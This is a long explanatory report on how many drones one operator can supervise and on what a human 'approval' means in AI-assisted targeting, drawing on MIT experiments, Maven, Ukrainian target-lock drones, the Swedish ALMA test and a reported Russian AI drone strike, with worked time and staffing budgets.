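fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queue wait + lost-awareness wait) + 1

If each drone in the example waits another 15 seconds per interaction, the estimated fan-out falls from seven to four (90 ÷ 30 + 1). With 75 seconds of waiting, it falls to two. A better autopilot could double the neglect time to 180 seconds, which would bring the estimate back to seven if the wait stayed at 15 seconds. But the wait might grow, because people also lose situation awareness when they are bored.

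The formula is more useful as a warning against assigning too many aircraft than as an account of how the operator's time is spent. Lost-awareness time belongs in the denominator because the operator could have spent it helping the aircraft but didn't. Including queue time is harder to justify because the operator spends it on another aircraft, and the formula already counts that aircraft's interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of how many aircraft a person could control.

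### Four aircraft at MIT

The measurements behind the extended formula come from an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005). Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were serving officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft, for an average of 120 hours. None had operated military drones. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to pass a practice test before starting.

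Each participant then ran two half-hour missions of 19 targets each. The drones flew themselves along a planned route, and each target had a short window for arming and firing. The operator's main job was to change the plan when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat, a cancelled target or a failure that forced a drone home. The easier mission had seven such events and the harder one had 13, some within a minute of each other. The simulation ran about four times faster than a real strike.

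The researchers built four versions of the software and assigned three people to each. The "manual" version listed targets and times in a table. The "passive" version showed the same information as coloured timelines. The "active" version also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at the same time, and recommended moving a target's deadline to spread out the work. In all three, the operator armed and fired the weapons. The "super-active" version used management by exception, arming and firing automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

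None of these was management by consent for strikes. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell treat the active version as the nearest equivalent, because the software suggested schedule changes and the operator accepted or ignored them. The software did not suggest whether to fire.

Operators gained points for destroying the right targets and lost points for hits on the drones, late returns and wrong targets. On the easier mission, the version they used made no significant difference to their scores. On the harder one, operators with management by exception scored highest and those with scheduling advice scored lowest. The exception group's scores were significantly higher than the scheduling-advice group's, but not significantly different from those of the manual and passive groups.

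The scheduling advice failed because operators acted on it too often. They could ask headquarters to delay a strike, and a request was almost certain to succeed 15 minutes ahead but had no chance at the last moment. Operators who saw future bottlenecks highlighted on the screen kept trying to remove them, though moving one deadline often created a new conflict later. Warnings about the next five minutes were much more reliable than warnings about the next fifteen, but under pressure the operators treated them alike. While they worked on the schedule, their drones flew through threat areas shown on the other screen.

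This contradicts a 2002 finding by Ruff and colleagues that people supervising up to four drones did best under management by consent, though they found no such advantage in a follow-up study. The MIT result is therefore weak evidence against consent in general, and better evidence that a small change in a display can overwhelm the person using it.

Lost situation awareness caused most of the waiting, accounting for 63% of wait time on the easier mission and 72% on the harder one, while queues accounted for only 5% and 11%. In one case an operator left a drone circling a target for over seven minutes, and it missed the remaining three targets on its route. Operators whose drones waited longer because of lost awareness had much lower scores (a correlation of −0.89). Some of that correlation comes from the scoring method, because the researchers added 30 seconds of waiting for every missed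 target and missed targets also lowered the score.

When Cummings and Mitchell included the waiting times from the harder mission in the fan-out formula, the estimated capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the version of the software. The smallest fall was under management by exception. A 36% cut would reduce an estimate of seven aircraft to between four and five. Automatic firing had removed much of the operator's work, but someone still had to notice when a drone was heading for the wrong place. The operators also seemed to have little attention to spare. They answered questions from a simulated commander about as slowly as those using the manual version, possibly because keeping track of events they weren't controlling took effort.

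The exception group made some serious mistakes despite its high score. Across the experiment, operators let drones destroy eight targets that headquarters had cancelled, seven of them on the harder mission. More of these errors happened with the manual and exception versions than with the other two, though with so few cases the difference could be chance. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias in the exception group, but that can't explain the errors in the manual group, which made the most and had no automatic firing to defer to. Mitchell and colleagues thought the plain timeline was the best choice overall because it performed moderately well on everything and had no major drawback.

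Some overloaded operators gave up on one or two of their four drones and ran the rest well, so an operator assigned four aircraft may in practice be supervising only two. Others tried to keep all four going and did badly with all of them. One of these operators left a drone circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent another drone through a threat area. This operator improved only after sending some aircraft home.

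Each version had only three participants, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The participants were also beginners. Mitchell and colleagues expected more training to shorten the waits caused by lost awareness in particular, but they still expected those waits to remain the largest.

### Why estimates run from four to twelve

Published estimates disagree largely because the people in the experiments did different jobs. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings et al.) compares nine sets of results and assesses how much of each job was done by software. In every study, software flew the aircraft.

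| What the person supervised | Who navigated | Who made mission decisions | Most vehicles handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small surveillance drones with an autopilot | Software, with human approval | Human | 2 |
| Drones in the studies by Ruff and colleagues | Software, with human approval or veto | Software, with human approval | 4 |
| Combat drones that proposed their own plans | Software, with human approval | Software, with human approval | 4 |
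| Combat drones attacking air defences | Software, with human approval | Human, from options or a suggestion | 5 |
| Munitions that searched for targets together | Software alone | Software, with human approval or veto | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Software, with human veto | Not part of the job | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software alone | Software, with human approval | 12 |

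The estimates are mostly four or five when a person has to approve both routes and mission decisions. They reach eight to twelve only when people do little of the navigation. The twelve Tomahawks were missiles on fast one-way flights, with little time or fuel for anything except a change of target. Their operators did not have to bring them home, search with their cameras or plan their next task. Air traffic controllers can handle eleven aircraft partly because each one has pilots on board. The figure of eight was based on the assumption that munitions could detect targets and coordinate which of them would attack, but real munitions could not yet do this in 2007.

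So a planner can't apply the missile study's figure of twelve to Reapers. The comparison between studies is also approximate, because Cummings and her co-authors assigned the automation levels afterwards, to studies designed to answer other questions. All the experiments were simulations, and nearly all used a single type of vehicle. An operator supervising a mixed group would also have to remember what each type can do.

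The studies also lacked a common standard for success. In most of them, an expert watched the operators and decided whether they were coping.

### Busy aircraft and good decisions

A more basic objection is that fan-out counts the aircraft an operator can keep busy and above some threshold of performance, without measuring how good the operator's decisions are. The count depends on where the researcher sets the threshold, and it can include a drone that is on course and on time but about to hit the wrong building.

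In the MIT data, a wrong strike had little effect on the fan-out estimate, because Mitchell and colleagues counted the time a drone spent arming and firing at a cancelled target as waiting time. Destroying that target was therefore treated as a short delay, and forgetting a drone that was harmlessly circling had a much larger effect. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that bombing a wrong target is probably much worse than missing a right one.

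*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested the formulas against what people achieved. Twelve participants directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robot still inside. To pick up each object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for studying a sensor image.

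The number of objects collected rose until teams reached six robots, then levelled off. But people with six or eight robots lost significantly more of them than people with two or four. The score, objects collected minus robots lost, was highest with four to six robots. If each lost robot had cancelled out ten objects, the best team size would probably have been smaller. Participants also got worse at choosing which robot to help next as the team grew, even though the time they spent on each robot hardly changed.

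None of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings tried consistently predicted the observed range. One counted how many robots were active, whether or not they were doing anything useful, so its estimate rose whenever the team got bigger. The original fan-out formula also gave higher estimates for bigger teams. It relies on neglect time, which is supposed to be a property of the robot, but people with only two robots kept interfering with them, so the measured neglect time was shorter than for people with eight. The version with waiting times gave steadier estimates, but they were too low.

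A better approach is to assign penalties to failure. Cummings and her co-authors describe a model of combat drones that added up penalties for fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by slow human decisions. Performance fell off significantly beyond about five aircraft, but the total penalty was lowest with between two and four. That range depends on the size of each penalty. The penalties they list do not include one for striking the wrong people, and adding a large enough one could push the best number down further.

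### One pilot, four Predators

In September 2005, before most of this research appeared, the Air Force began testing a ground station from which one pilot controlled four Predators over Nevada. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*, the pilot could engage a target with one aircraft while the other three stood by. Each aircraft had its own sensor operator.

*Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports that the system became operational in March 2006 and was used to fly a mission over Iraq. Pilots learned on real missions, starting with one or two aircraft and moving up to three, and the squadron expected them to reach four by January 2007. Its director of operations said the system allowed more flights per pilot and per ground station, both of which were scarce.

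The practice does not seem to have lasted. In 2011 McGrogan and Schneider wrote about multi-aircraft control of the Predator as a future concept. A photo caption from AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, calls a December 2023 flight the "first attempt" to operate several remote aircraft from a single point of control. Whoever wrote it was apparently unaware of the Nevada tests 18 years earlier.

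Judging by McGrogan and Schneider's workload model, pilot overload is one reason why the Air Force might have struggled. The model scores how heavily each task draws on the pilot's sight, hearing, thought and other capacities, then adds a penalty when simultaneous tasks compete for the same ones. After talking to serving Predator pilots, they set 60 as the score above which performance might suffer over long periods. With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, pilots stayed below 25 for 91% of the time and never reached 60. With four aircraft on quiet missions, they were above 60 for 21% of the time. When one of the missions became eventful, the score regularly passed 100, and radio and chat messages added much of the load.

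The thesis's workload model casts doubt on its savings figures. The 67% saving in pilots came from a simulation that assumed one pilot could handle any number of aircraft, but the workload model predicts that four would overload the pilot for a fifth of a quiet shift.

Later designs deal with the problem by changing the number of aircraft per pilot during the mission. GA-ASI's *Multi mission Control datasheet*, from the aircraft division of General Atomics, describes software that monitors several drones during transit and routine work and alerts the operator to problems. If one of them has to carry out a strike, the pilot hands it to a dedicated crew at another ground station, according to the trade site UAS Vision. One pilot can thus supervise several aircraft during quiet periods, but the force still needs crews on standby, and may not have enough if too many aircraft have to strike at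 the same time. Each strike also requires a handover, a step that has caused accidents since the Hunter.

The 2023 flight was part of a special operations plan called the Adaptive Airborne Enterprise. A pilot and a sensor operator controlled three Reapers at once, for about 30 minutes according to SOFX's *AFSOC advances with three MQ-9 Reapers controlled by single crew*. One sensor operator served all three aircraft, which the Predator scheme had never done. But half an hour is a small part of a Reaper's patrol. Givens's *Understanding AFSOC’s Adaptive Airborne Enterprise* sets out the next steps, in which one crew would control different types of drone, then whole formations, from mobile sites or from the back of another aircraft. The Reaper would also carry and launch smaller drones. Army Recognition's *US special forces to modify MQ-9 Reaper to launch drone swarms* reports that by 2026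 the command was planning for five human-machine interface systems to let one operator or crew run several drones.

### Supervising a swarm

In a swarm, the operator tells a group of drones to do a task, such as search a block of streets, and software divides the work among them. Adding a drone to the group takes little extra operator time. Fan-out then limits the number of groups, or of separate problems that software passes to the operator, more than the number of aircraft.

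DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explored this in its OFFSET programme, which aimed to support small infantry units in cities with up to 250 air and ground robots. Raytheon, one of the contractors, reported in 2022 that one operator had controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones in a field exercise. That is more than ten times the highest figure in the 2007 comparison, but the operator directed the drones in groups and could not have examined what each one was doing.

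Swarms in combat have been much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. The software reduced the crew for a mission from nine people to three, which is still one person per drone. The American uncrewed fighters that flew in formation in November 2026 are also at an early stage.

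Software can divide up a search without human approval, but under management by consent, a person must approve every strike. If 100 drones each proposed one strike every ten minutes, their supervisor would have to judge a new proposal every six seconds. The force could add supervisors, which would undo the reduction in crew, or it could let a single approval cover many strikes.

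## What happens when an operator is asked to approve or deny

One approval can cover a single vehicle, every vehicle of a certain type, or any target that software finds within an area marked on a map. The operator may give it seconds before a weapon hits or long before the weapon has found a target. The simplest case is a single strike, such as the one software proposes against the missile launcher at the river crossing.

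### From a shape under the trees to a strike

The software first has to detect something in the drone's video, which is a series of still pictures. It searches each picture for shapes like those its developers trained it on and marks any matches on the screen. The operator can look at a marked patch and judge whether anything is there. But to check that the software missed nothing, the operator has to search the whole picture, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

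How the software marks the video matters too. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI in targeting. She describes early trials in Somalia, where the software marked everything and judged each frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off. Analysts soon stopped using it. The team also had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering the person with a blob, which could hide a weapon on their shoulder. After more work, the software spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed.

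Next, the software classifies the shape as a launcher, usually with a confidence score. The operator can compare the label with the picture, but a logging truck may look much the same from above. The score isn't independent evidence, because the same software produces it. The operator also can't assume that nine in ten labels scored at 90% are right unless someone has confirmed this in similar terrain and weather. An operator can't spot a pattern of errors from one label, but users sometimes notice a problem over many detections. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who said they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it.

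A check is independent only if it uses something the software did not produce, such as a report from a soldier who can see the vehicle. Even a separate source may have passed through other software. *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a report by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, follows a fictional strike through six stages, from gathering data to assessing the damage. Antipov (2026), in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге*, cites an example from the report's co-author Sophia Goodfriend, in which an operator reads a machine-translated social media post and cannot check the translation. If a mistranslated post seems to confirm a mistaken label, the operator sees two sources agreeing. Because the strike is fictional, the report can show how errors pass from one program to the next, but not how often they do.

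If there are several possible targets, the software ranks them. The operator can see the order and disagree with it, but somebody else decided earlier how much each factor should count in the ranking. A busy operator may never look at the objects near the bottom of the list.

The software then proposes a strike, which adds a location and a weapon to the label. A weapon that steers by coordinates goes to that location, whatever the picture shows. An operator can recognize the launcher correctly and still approve a strike on the wrong spot if the software has placed the launcher 50 metres from where it stands. Comparing the video with a map may reveal the error. The operator also has to trust that nobody is standing just outside the picture and that the list of nearby schools and hospitals is up to date.

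The operator can accept the proposal, reject it or ask for more evidence. A second drone might look under the trees from the other bank, but the vehicle may drive off in the meantime. If the operator accepts, the software passes the order to the weapon. The operator can watch the explosion, but smoke and wreckage may not show whether the vehicle was a launcher.

### Four choices for the designer

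Before an operator sees a proposed strike, someone has already decided whether it will go ahead if the operator does not respond. It will not under management by consent, but it will under management by exception. One mission can use both rules at different times. For example, an officer may have to approve a search area before a drone takes off, after which the drone attacks vehicles it finds there without further approval. The mission requires consent, but each attack goes ahead if no one responds.

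Designers also choose the scope of an approval. An operator who approves a single object can examine it. If the operator approves a type of target, such as launchers, the software determines which objects fit that description. Approving an area and a period also relies on a prediction of what will be there during that time.

An operator can withdraw an approval after launch only if the link works, the weapon can still abort, and the operator finds out that something has changed. Because of this last condition, a stop button is of little use to an operator who no longer has current information about the situation.

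Finally, the operator may or may not be able to choose an option that the software has not listed. Suppose the launcher is real but a bus is about to pass it. An operator who can only approve or deny cannot answer "in two minutes". The same problem arises if the software lists three aircraft that all carry large bombs when a small missile would do. Operators who can write their own answer can correct a badly framed question, though writing takes longer than pressing a button.

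### Maven, from a yellow box to a strike order

Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main software for finding targets and organizing strikes on them. It is a *decision support system*, meaning it analyzes data and recommends actions for a human to accept or reject. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the path through the system.

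The software gathers drone video, satellite images, radar data and other intelligence on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The map outlines friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue. Human analysts review the labels, and a user can then select one of the boxed targets.

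Maven next proposes ways to strike the target. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen, and later watches its effects through the same feeds. In a demonstration described by Al-Monitor (2026), a Pentagon official said that Maven "magically" turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow. The word is unfortunate because a commander is supposed to be able to question that workflow.

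Several people may approve a target before it is attacked. Probasco lists the steps that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised while it helped develop Maven. Soldiers found and identified possible targets, located them, narrowed them down to those they could lawfully attack, put them in order of priority and assigned them to firing units. The software then sent a strike request to the chain of command for approval. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early version of this process, used in a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. A program searched satellite pictures and picked out an old tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

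Each person who approves a strike checks something different, so several approvals are not several independent checks. The analyst confirms that the box contains a tank, a lawyer or planner confirms that the force may attack it, and a commander confirms that the target justifies using a rocket. If the analyst is wrong, the others may do their own jobs well and still pass the mistake along. Maven can also show users different data depending on their role and security clearance. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but the person with the most authority may not see the same evidence as the person who checked the picture.

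Militaries can also automate more of the steps between these people. In May 2026, Palantir representatives described to Rozouvan an arrangement in which a human approves a target and software then connects the sensor to the weapon (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In one example, Palantir's software sent the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer over a military data link, and the pilot only had to release the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information on a phone or tablet and passed it on. The pilot makes the last decision but may have had no part in identifying the target.

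Some of Maven's newer tools make the evidence harder for an operator to check. According to CSIS, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. An operator can check one detection against its picture in a few moments, but nobody can check thousands before deciding whether the pattern is real.

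CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. It bases this partly on a statement by Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. Putting everything on one screen would leave them more time to think, unless commanders used that time to make more decisions. Probasco reports that Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to attack and which to dismiss, which would use up much of the time saved. The results that CSIS cites measure speed and staffing, so they don't show whether operators approve fewer wrong targets than before.

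### Locking on before the link fails

Many Ukrainian attack drones are small, cheap aircraft whose operators fly them by live video. The link tends to fail near the target, because a jammer has more effect as the drone approaches it, and hills or buildings can block the signal when the drone descends to attack. *Terminal guidance* is onboard software meant to solve this problem by steering the drone over the last stretch without the operator.

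The operator flies the drone towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software stores what that patch of the picture looks like, finds it again in the next frame, and steers to keep it centred. If the link then fails, the drone keeps flying towards it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away hits the vehicle about 18 seconds later.

The operator in this case chooses the target and sees it on live video, which is more direct than approving a box that software has drawn. The approval also covers only one vehicle. After the lock, though, the operator has to trust the tracking software to stay on that vehicle when a similar one drives past. If the video cuts out, they won't see a passenger get out or an ambulance pull up alongside. If the drone receives no signal from the operator, it won't strike before the lock but will strike after it, because the software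 is designed to continue the attack without a signal.

Other drones may do more than follow a marked object. DroneXL's *Percepto Opens Its Inspection AI to Rival Drones Under a New CEO* (2026) describes Ukraine's Kolibri as an autonomous drone that flies 25 miles and finishes strikes alone after losing its link. "Finishing" could mean tracking a vehicle the operator has already locked, or searching for another vehicle of the right type, in which case the operator has approved a category of vehicle.

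An approval to attack one object can easily become an approval to attack any object of that type. Suppose a truck that the software has locked onto drives behind a barn. If the software drops the target, the approval still covers only that truck. If it waits for a truck to come out the other side, it may attack a different one, which the operator never approved.

### Approving an area

In September 2026, the technology press reported that a Swedish-made drone had chosen and struck a target by itself. The strike took place in January, during a demonstration by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors at a test range in Karlskoga. The drone was part of ALMA, which Nordic Defence Sector describes as a Bofors concept for a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that can circle while it searches for a target. The Swedish company Scaleout supplied the drone's targeting software.

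Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the software detects and labels vehicles in the camera picture, then estimates each one's distance by comparing its apparent size with the known dimensions of that vehicle type. Single estimates were off by as much as 5%. Averaging several, with more weight on those with higher confidence, reduced the error to one or two metres.

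It then scores every vehicle it has detected, and the drone goes after the one with the highest score. Operators can set the priorities before the mission. If a more valuable vehicle comes into view on the way, the drone can switch to it without human approval. If the target disappears, the drone flies to the target's last known position and resumes the attack once it detects the target again with enough confidence.

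In the January test, the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). Scaleout lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as target types. The engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of those, or the team may have added it to the list. The difference would matter in a real attack, because someone who approves "launchers" as targets is relying on whatever the software classifies as a launcher.

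People had a larger role in the test than coverage of it suggested. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) described drones that need no human input and no outside communications, but *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) pointed out that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans. People also set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. InternetUA adds that the link stayed up throughout and that a pilot stood by to take over but never had to.

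The test was less extreme than the headlines suggested, because a standby pilot could have stopped the strike. The arrangement resembled management by exception. Scaleout designed the software for places where jamming cuts the link and nobody can step in. The test showed that the software could find and hit a vehicle on a range, but it could not show how well people would do without the option to intervene, because they had that option during the test.

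A human-drawn boundary limits where the software can make mistakes, but the number of mistakes depends on what is inside the boundary. Suppose an area contains 5 launchers and 200 ordinary trucks, and the software recognizes 90% of launchers and mistakes 2% of trucks for launchers. On average, it will label 4.5 launchers and 4 trucks as launchers, so nearly half of those labels will be wrong. With only 10 trucks in the area, almost all of them would be right. An officer who approves an area therefore needs to know how much civilian traffic it contains, which the manufacturer's accuracy figure doesn't include.

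The software can also change. Scaleout offers a system that sends updated recognition models to whole swarms without manual work. These updates could help the software cope with new camouflage, but an officer who saw it perform well last month may be approving the decisions of a different version today.

A Russian drone may already have killed civilians under a similar arrangement. On July 6, 2026, a small winged drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that operators had directed it towards a particular location. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators believe AI then chose the final target, and that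 the drone hit a wall while heading for the petrol station. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that investigators found unencrypted object-recognition code in the wreckage. Such code can show what the drone was programmed to detect, but it does not prove on its own what the software selected that day, and the investigators work for one side in the war. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) calls the drone "fully autonomous", which leaves out the operators who sent it there.

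The practice is older than current AI. InternetUA notes that Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. An air defence radar can be detected by its signal, and because few civilian objects emit anything similar, it is much harder to misidentify than a truck seen from above.

### How the three arrangements compare

| | Maven Smart System | Ukrainian drone with target lock | Swedish drone in the January test |
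|---|---|---|---|
| What the human approves | A target and a way to strike it | One object | A mission within set limits |
| What the human sees when approving | A boxed image, a map and other intelligence | Live video of the object | A map and settings, but no target yet |
| Who picks the target | A human, from software's suggestions | A human | Software |
| What silence means | No strike | No strike before the lock, a strike after it | A strike, once someone has started the mission |
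| Can the human withdraw approval after launch? | Depends on the weapon | Only while the link works | Yes in the test, through the standby pilot, but not if the link fails |
| Can the human choose an unlisted option? | Yes, by dismissing the suggestions and planning another strike | Yes, by aiming at anything in view | Before launch, or by having the pilot take over |

In all three cases, a spokesman could truthfully say a human approved the strike. For Maven, this could mean a commander compared a picture with other intelligence and chose a weapon. With a target lock, it means an operator saw a vehicle and aimed at it. In the Swedish test, the people who approved the mission had not yet seen the vehicle the drone would hit.

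Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, set a stricter standard in March 2026, during the war with Iran. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans will always make the final decisions about what to shoot, what not to shoot and when. Maven can meet that standard if the person ordering the strike has examined the target. A target lock meets it for what to shoot and nearly meets it for when to shoot. Area approval doesn't meet it in any ordinary sense, because software decides which vehicle to hit and when.

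### The case for approving early

The strongest military reason for early approval is that an enemy can jam the link, and a drone that has to wait for permission then can't attack. InternetUA describes a drone that needs no link as practically immune to jamming and far more likely to complete its mission. Broad approval also spares a swarm's supervisor from judging every strike separately.

Deciding earlier can also lead to a better decision. An officer who approves an area the evening before can study maps, consult a lawyer and ask who lives there, while an operator who gets a proposal during an attack may have only a few seconds to look at a blurred picture. If that operator would have approved nearly anything, moving the decision earlier loses little and may allow more thought.

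The objection to approving a mission in advance is that the officer is deciding about things that have not happened yet. The Swedish drone flew five kilometres at roughly 20 metres a second, which takes just over four minutes in a straight line. A car at 50 kilometres an hour can drive about three and a half kilometres in that time. A road that was empty when the officer approved the mission may have a family on it when the drone arrives. More planning doesn't solve this, because the family was not yet on the road when the mission was planned.

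Designers can let the approval arrangement change during a flight. Scaleout built its software in separate parts, so a drone can search and report without attacking, and it sends its detections to the ground whenever a link is available. A force could require approval of each target while the link works and rely on the earlier area approval only when the link fails. Where jamming is constant, though, the force would normally be relying on the area approval.

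Early approval is therefore easiest to defend where little can change between the decision and the strike, as on a closed test range in winter or perhaps a stretch of open sea for half an hour. It is harder to defend at a petrol station in a city, where anyone can drive up after the operators have sent the drone.

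## How much time the supervisor has

An operator can spend only as much time on a decision as the rest of the system leaves. Software needs time to detect and label an object, the picture needs time to reach the operator and the answer to travel back, and the weapon needs time to act on it. What remains is the operator's time budget:

time for the human = time until the action must start − machine processing − link delay both ways − time to carry out the command

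In that time the operator has to notice the proposal, understand it, check it and choose. Checking is the easiest step to skip, because the operator can choose without it. If the operator is busy with another aircraft, the delay leaves less time for these steps.

Two examples with invented round numbers show how far budgets can differ.

| | Incoming missile | Planned strike on a building |
|---|---|---|
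| Time until the action must start | 42 seconds | 8 hours |
| Machine processing | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Link delay | 1 second | A few seconds |
| Carrying out the command | 6 seconds | 1 hour |
| Left for the human | 25 seconds | About 6 hours 50 minutes |

In the air defence example, a radar detects a cruise missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second. The defenders have to hit it at least 3 kilometres out. The missile takes 48 seconds to reach that point and the interceptor takes 6, so the interceptor must leave within 42 seconds of detection. Radar and software take 10 seconds to confirm and label the track, messages take a second, and the launcher needs 6 seconds to turn and fire.

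If the operator takes 3 of the remaining 25 seconds to notice the alarm, 7 to understand it, and 3 to choose and press a button, 12 seconds are left to check that the object is not a friendly jet. That may be enough to look at its height and heading, but probably not to call another unit and wait for an answer.

A faster computer could give the operator at most 10 more seconds, while a radar that detected the missile at 30 kilometres would give 60 more. If the missile flew twice as fast, the operator would have one second, which is enough for software to fire but not for a person to check anything.

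For the planned strike, software proposes a building as a target at ten in the evening, and the attack is set for six the next morning. Preparing the weapon takes an hour, so a reviewer has most of the night to compare new satellite pictures with old ones, find out who uses the building and consult a lawyer. The commander set the deadline and can usually move it.

This difference matters when people use air defence to justify automation elsewhere. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), accepts that there is a serious case for AI-enabled autonomy, partly because AI shortens decision cycles. But it warns against extending autonomous targeting from the narrow conditions of air defence to ground combat and cities. When a missile is 48 seconds away, there is good reason to let software act quickly against it, but that reason doesn't apply to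 a building that will still be there the next day.

### When time runs out

Under management by consent, the interceptor fires only if the operator approves. An operator who is still checking after 25 seconds has in effect denied the launch, so the missile gets through and the defenders may lose a ship. Under management by exception, the interceptor fires at 25 seconds unless the operator has vetoed it. An operator who is still checking then has in effect approved the launch, and the interceptor may shoot down a friendly jet.

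Management by exception lets the interceptor launch without a response from the operator, but it doesn't give the operator more time to think. The veto period has to end before the interceptor must launch, so it can last 25 seconds at most. MIT researchers gave their simulated drone operators 30 seconds to veto a strike, which would be too long here.

Letting the machine act without waiting for approval helps a lot against a missile but very little against a building. If a planned strike needs approval and the reviewer misses the deadline, the building survives until the next night and the force can try again, whereas nobody can undo a strike that went ahead by default. Waiting for approval therefore does the least military harm where the operator has the most time to give it.

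### Speed and volume

The reviewer in the second example had almost seven hours because there was only one building to review. With 40 to review before the same dawn, the reviewer would have about ten minutes for each.

Speed is how quickly someone must make one decision, and volume is how many decisions arrive. Adding staff helps a great deal with volume, because if 40 buildings need review, a second reviewer can take 20 of them, but it helps little with speed, because two people cannot understand the same alarm in half the time.

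As an illustration, suppose software produces 1,000 proposals a day.

| Time spent on each proposal | Person-hours a day | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 125 |

One person can review the whole list of targets at 20 seconds each, but spending ten minutes on each takes 21 people. When there is time to spend ten minutes on a target, a rushed review is therefore partly the result of a decision about how many people to assign.

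The table understates the staff needed because its figures are based on reviewers working without pause. Several studies found that operators did worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping reviewers within that limit would take 30 people for ten-minute reviews. Proposals also arrive unevenly. If half of them came in one hour and reviewers had to answer them within that hour, ten-minute reviews would take 84 people. Reviewers must also know the region and how to read its imagery, which a force can't teach them in a week.

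A commander who doesn't have 21 reviewers can have the system propose fewer targets, either by raising the confidence score that a label needs before it reaches a reviewer or by postponing less urgent strikes. Both options reduce military effectiveness somewhat, as does spending money on analysts instead of something else.

### Replanning a strike in 90 seconds

According to psychologists, people cope with too little time by working faster, concentrating on the information that seems most important, or leaving some of it out. Someone reviewing a strike could also rely on the software.

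Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested this last possibility at MIT in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly students, who planned attacks with Tomahawk cruise missiles. Each participant assigned missiles from several ships to missions, but there were not enough missiles for every mission. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. A good plan also covered the important missions first, using missiles that were likely to hit and that came from ships due back in port soon.

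Participants could pair missiles and missions by hand or ask the computer for a plan. They knew the computer's plan would always satisfy the rules on warheads and navigation but would probably not be the best possible.

Each participant completed two five-minute sessions. One ran without interruption. In the other, headquarters reversed the missions' order of priority after three and a half minutes, which left participants 90 seconds to replan.

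Participants used the automation more in the interrupted session. The odds of more frequent use were twice as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.42. If a third of participants had used the automation in the calm session, doubling the odds would raise that share to half, not two-thirds.

Participants' problem-solving strategies did not change significantly under pressure. Three recurring sequences of mouse actions, such as browsing, selecting and then making a match, covered about 85% of everything they did, and none became significantly more or less common. Overall scores did not differ significantly either. With 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in strategies or scores.

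The extra calls may reflect additional work as well as haste. The new orders required a second plan, so participants had a reason to press the button again even if they didn't feel rushed. Boussemart and colleagues found no significant difference in automation use during the first three and a half minutes, when both sessions were alike. That rules out a difference between the two starting problems, but it doesn't separate the effect of time pressure from that of the additional work.

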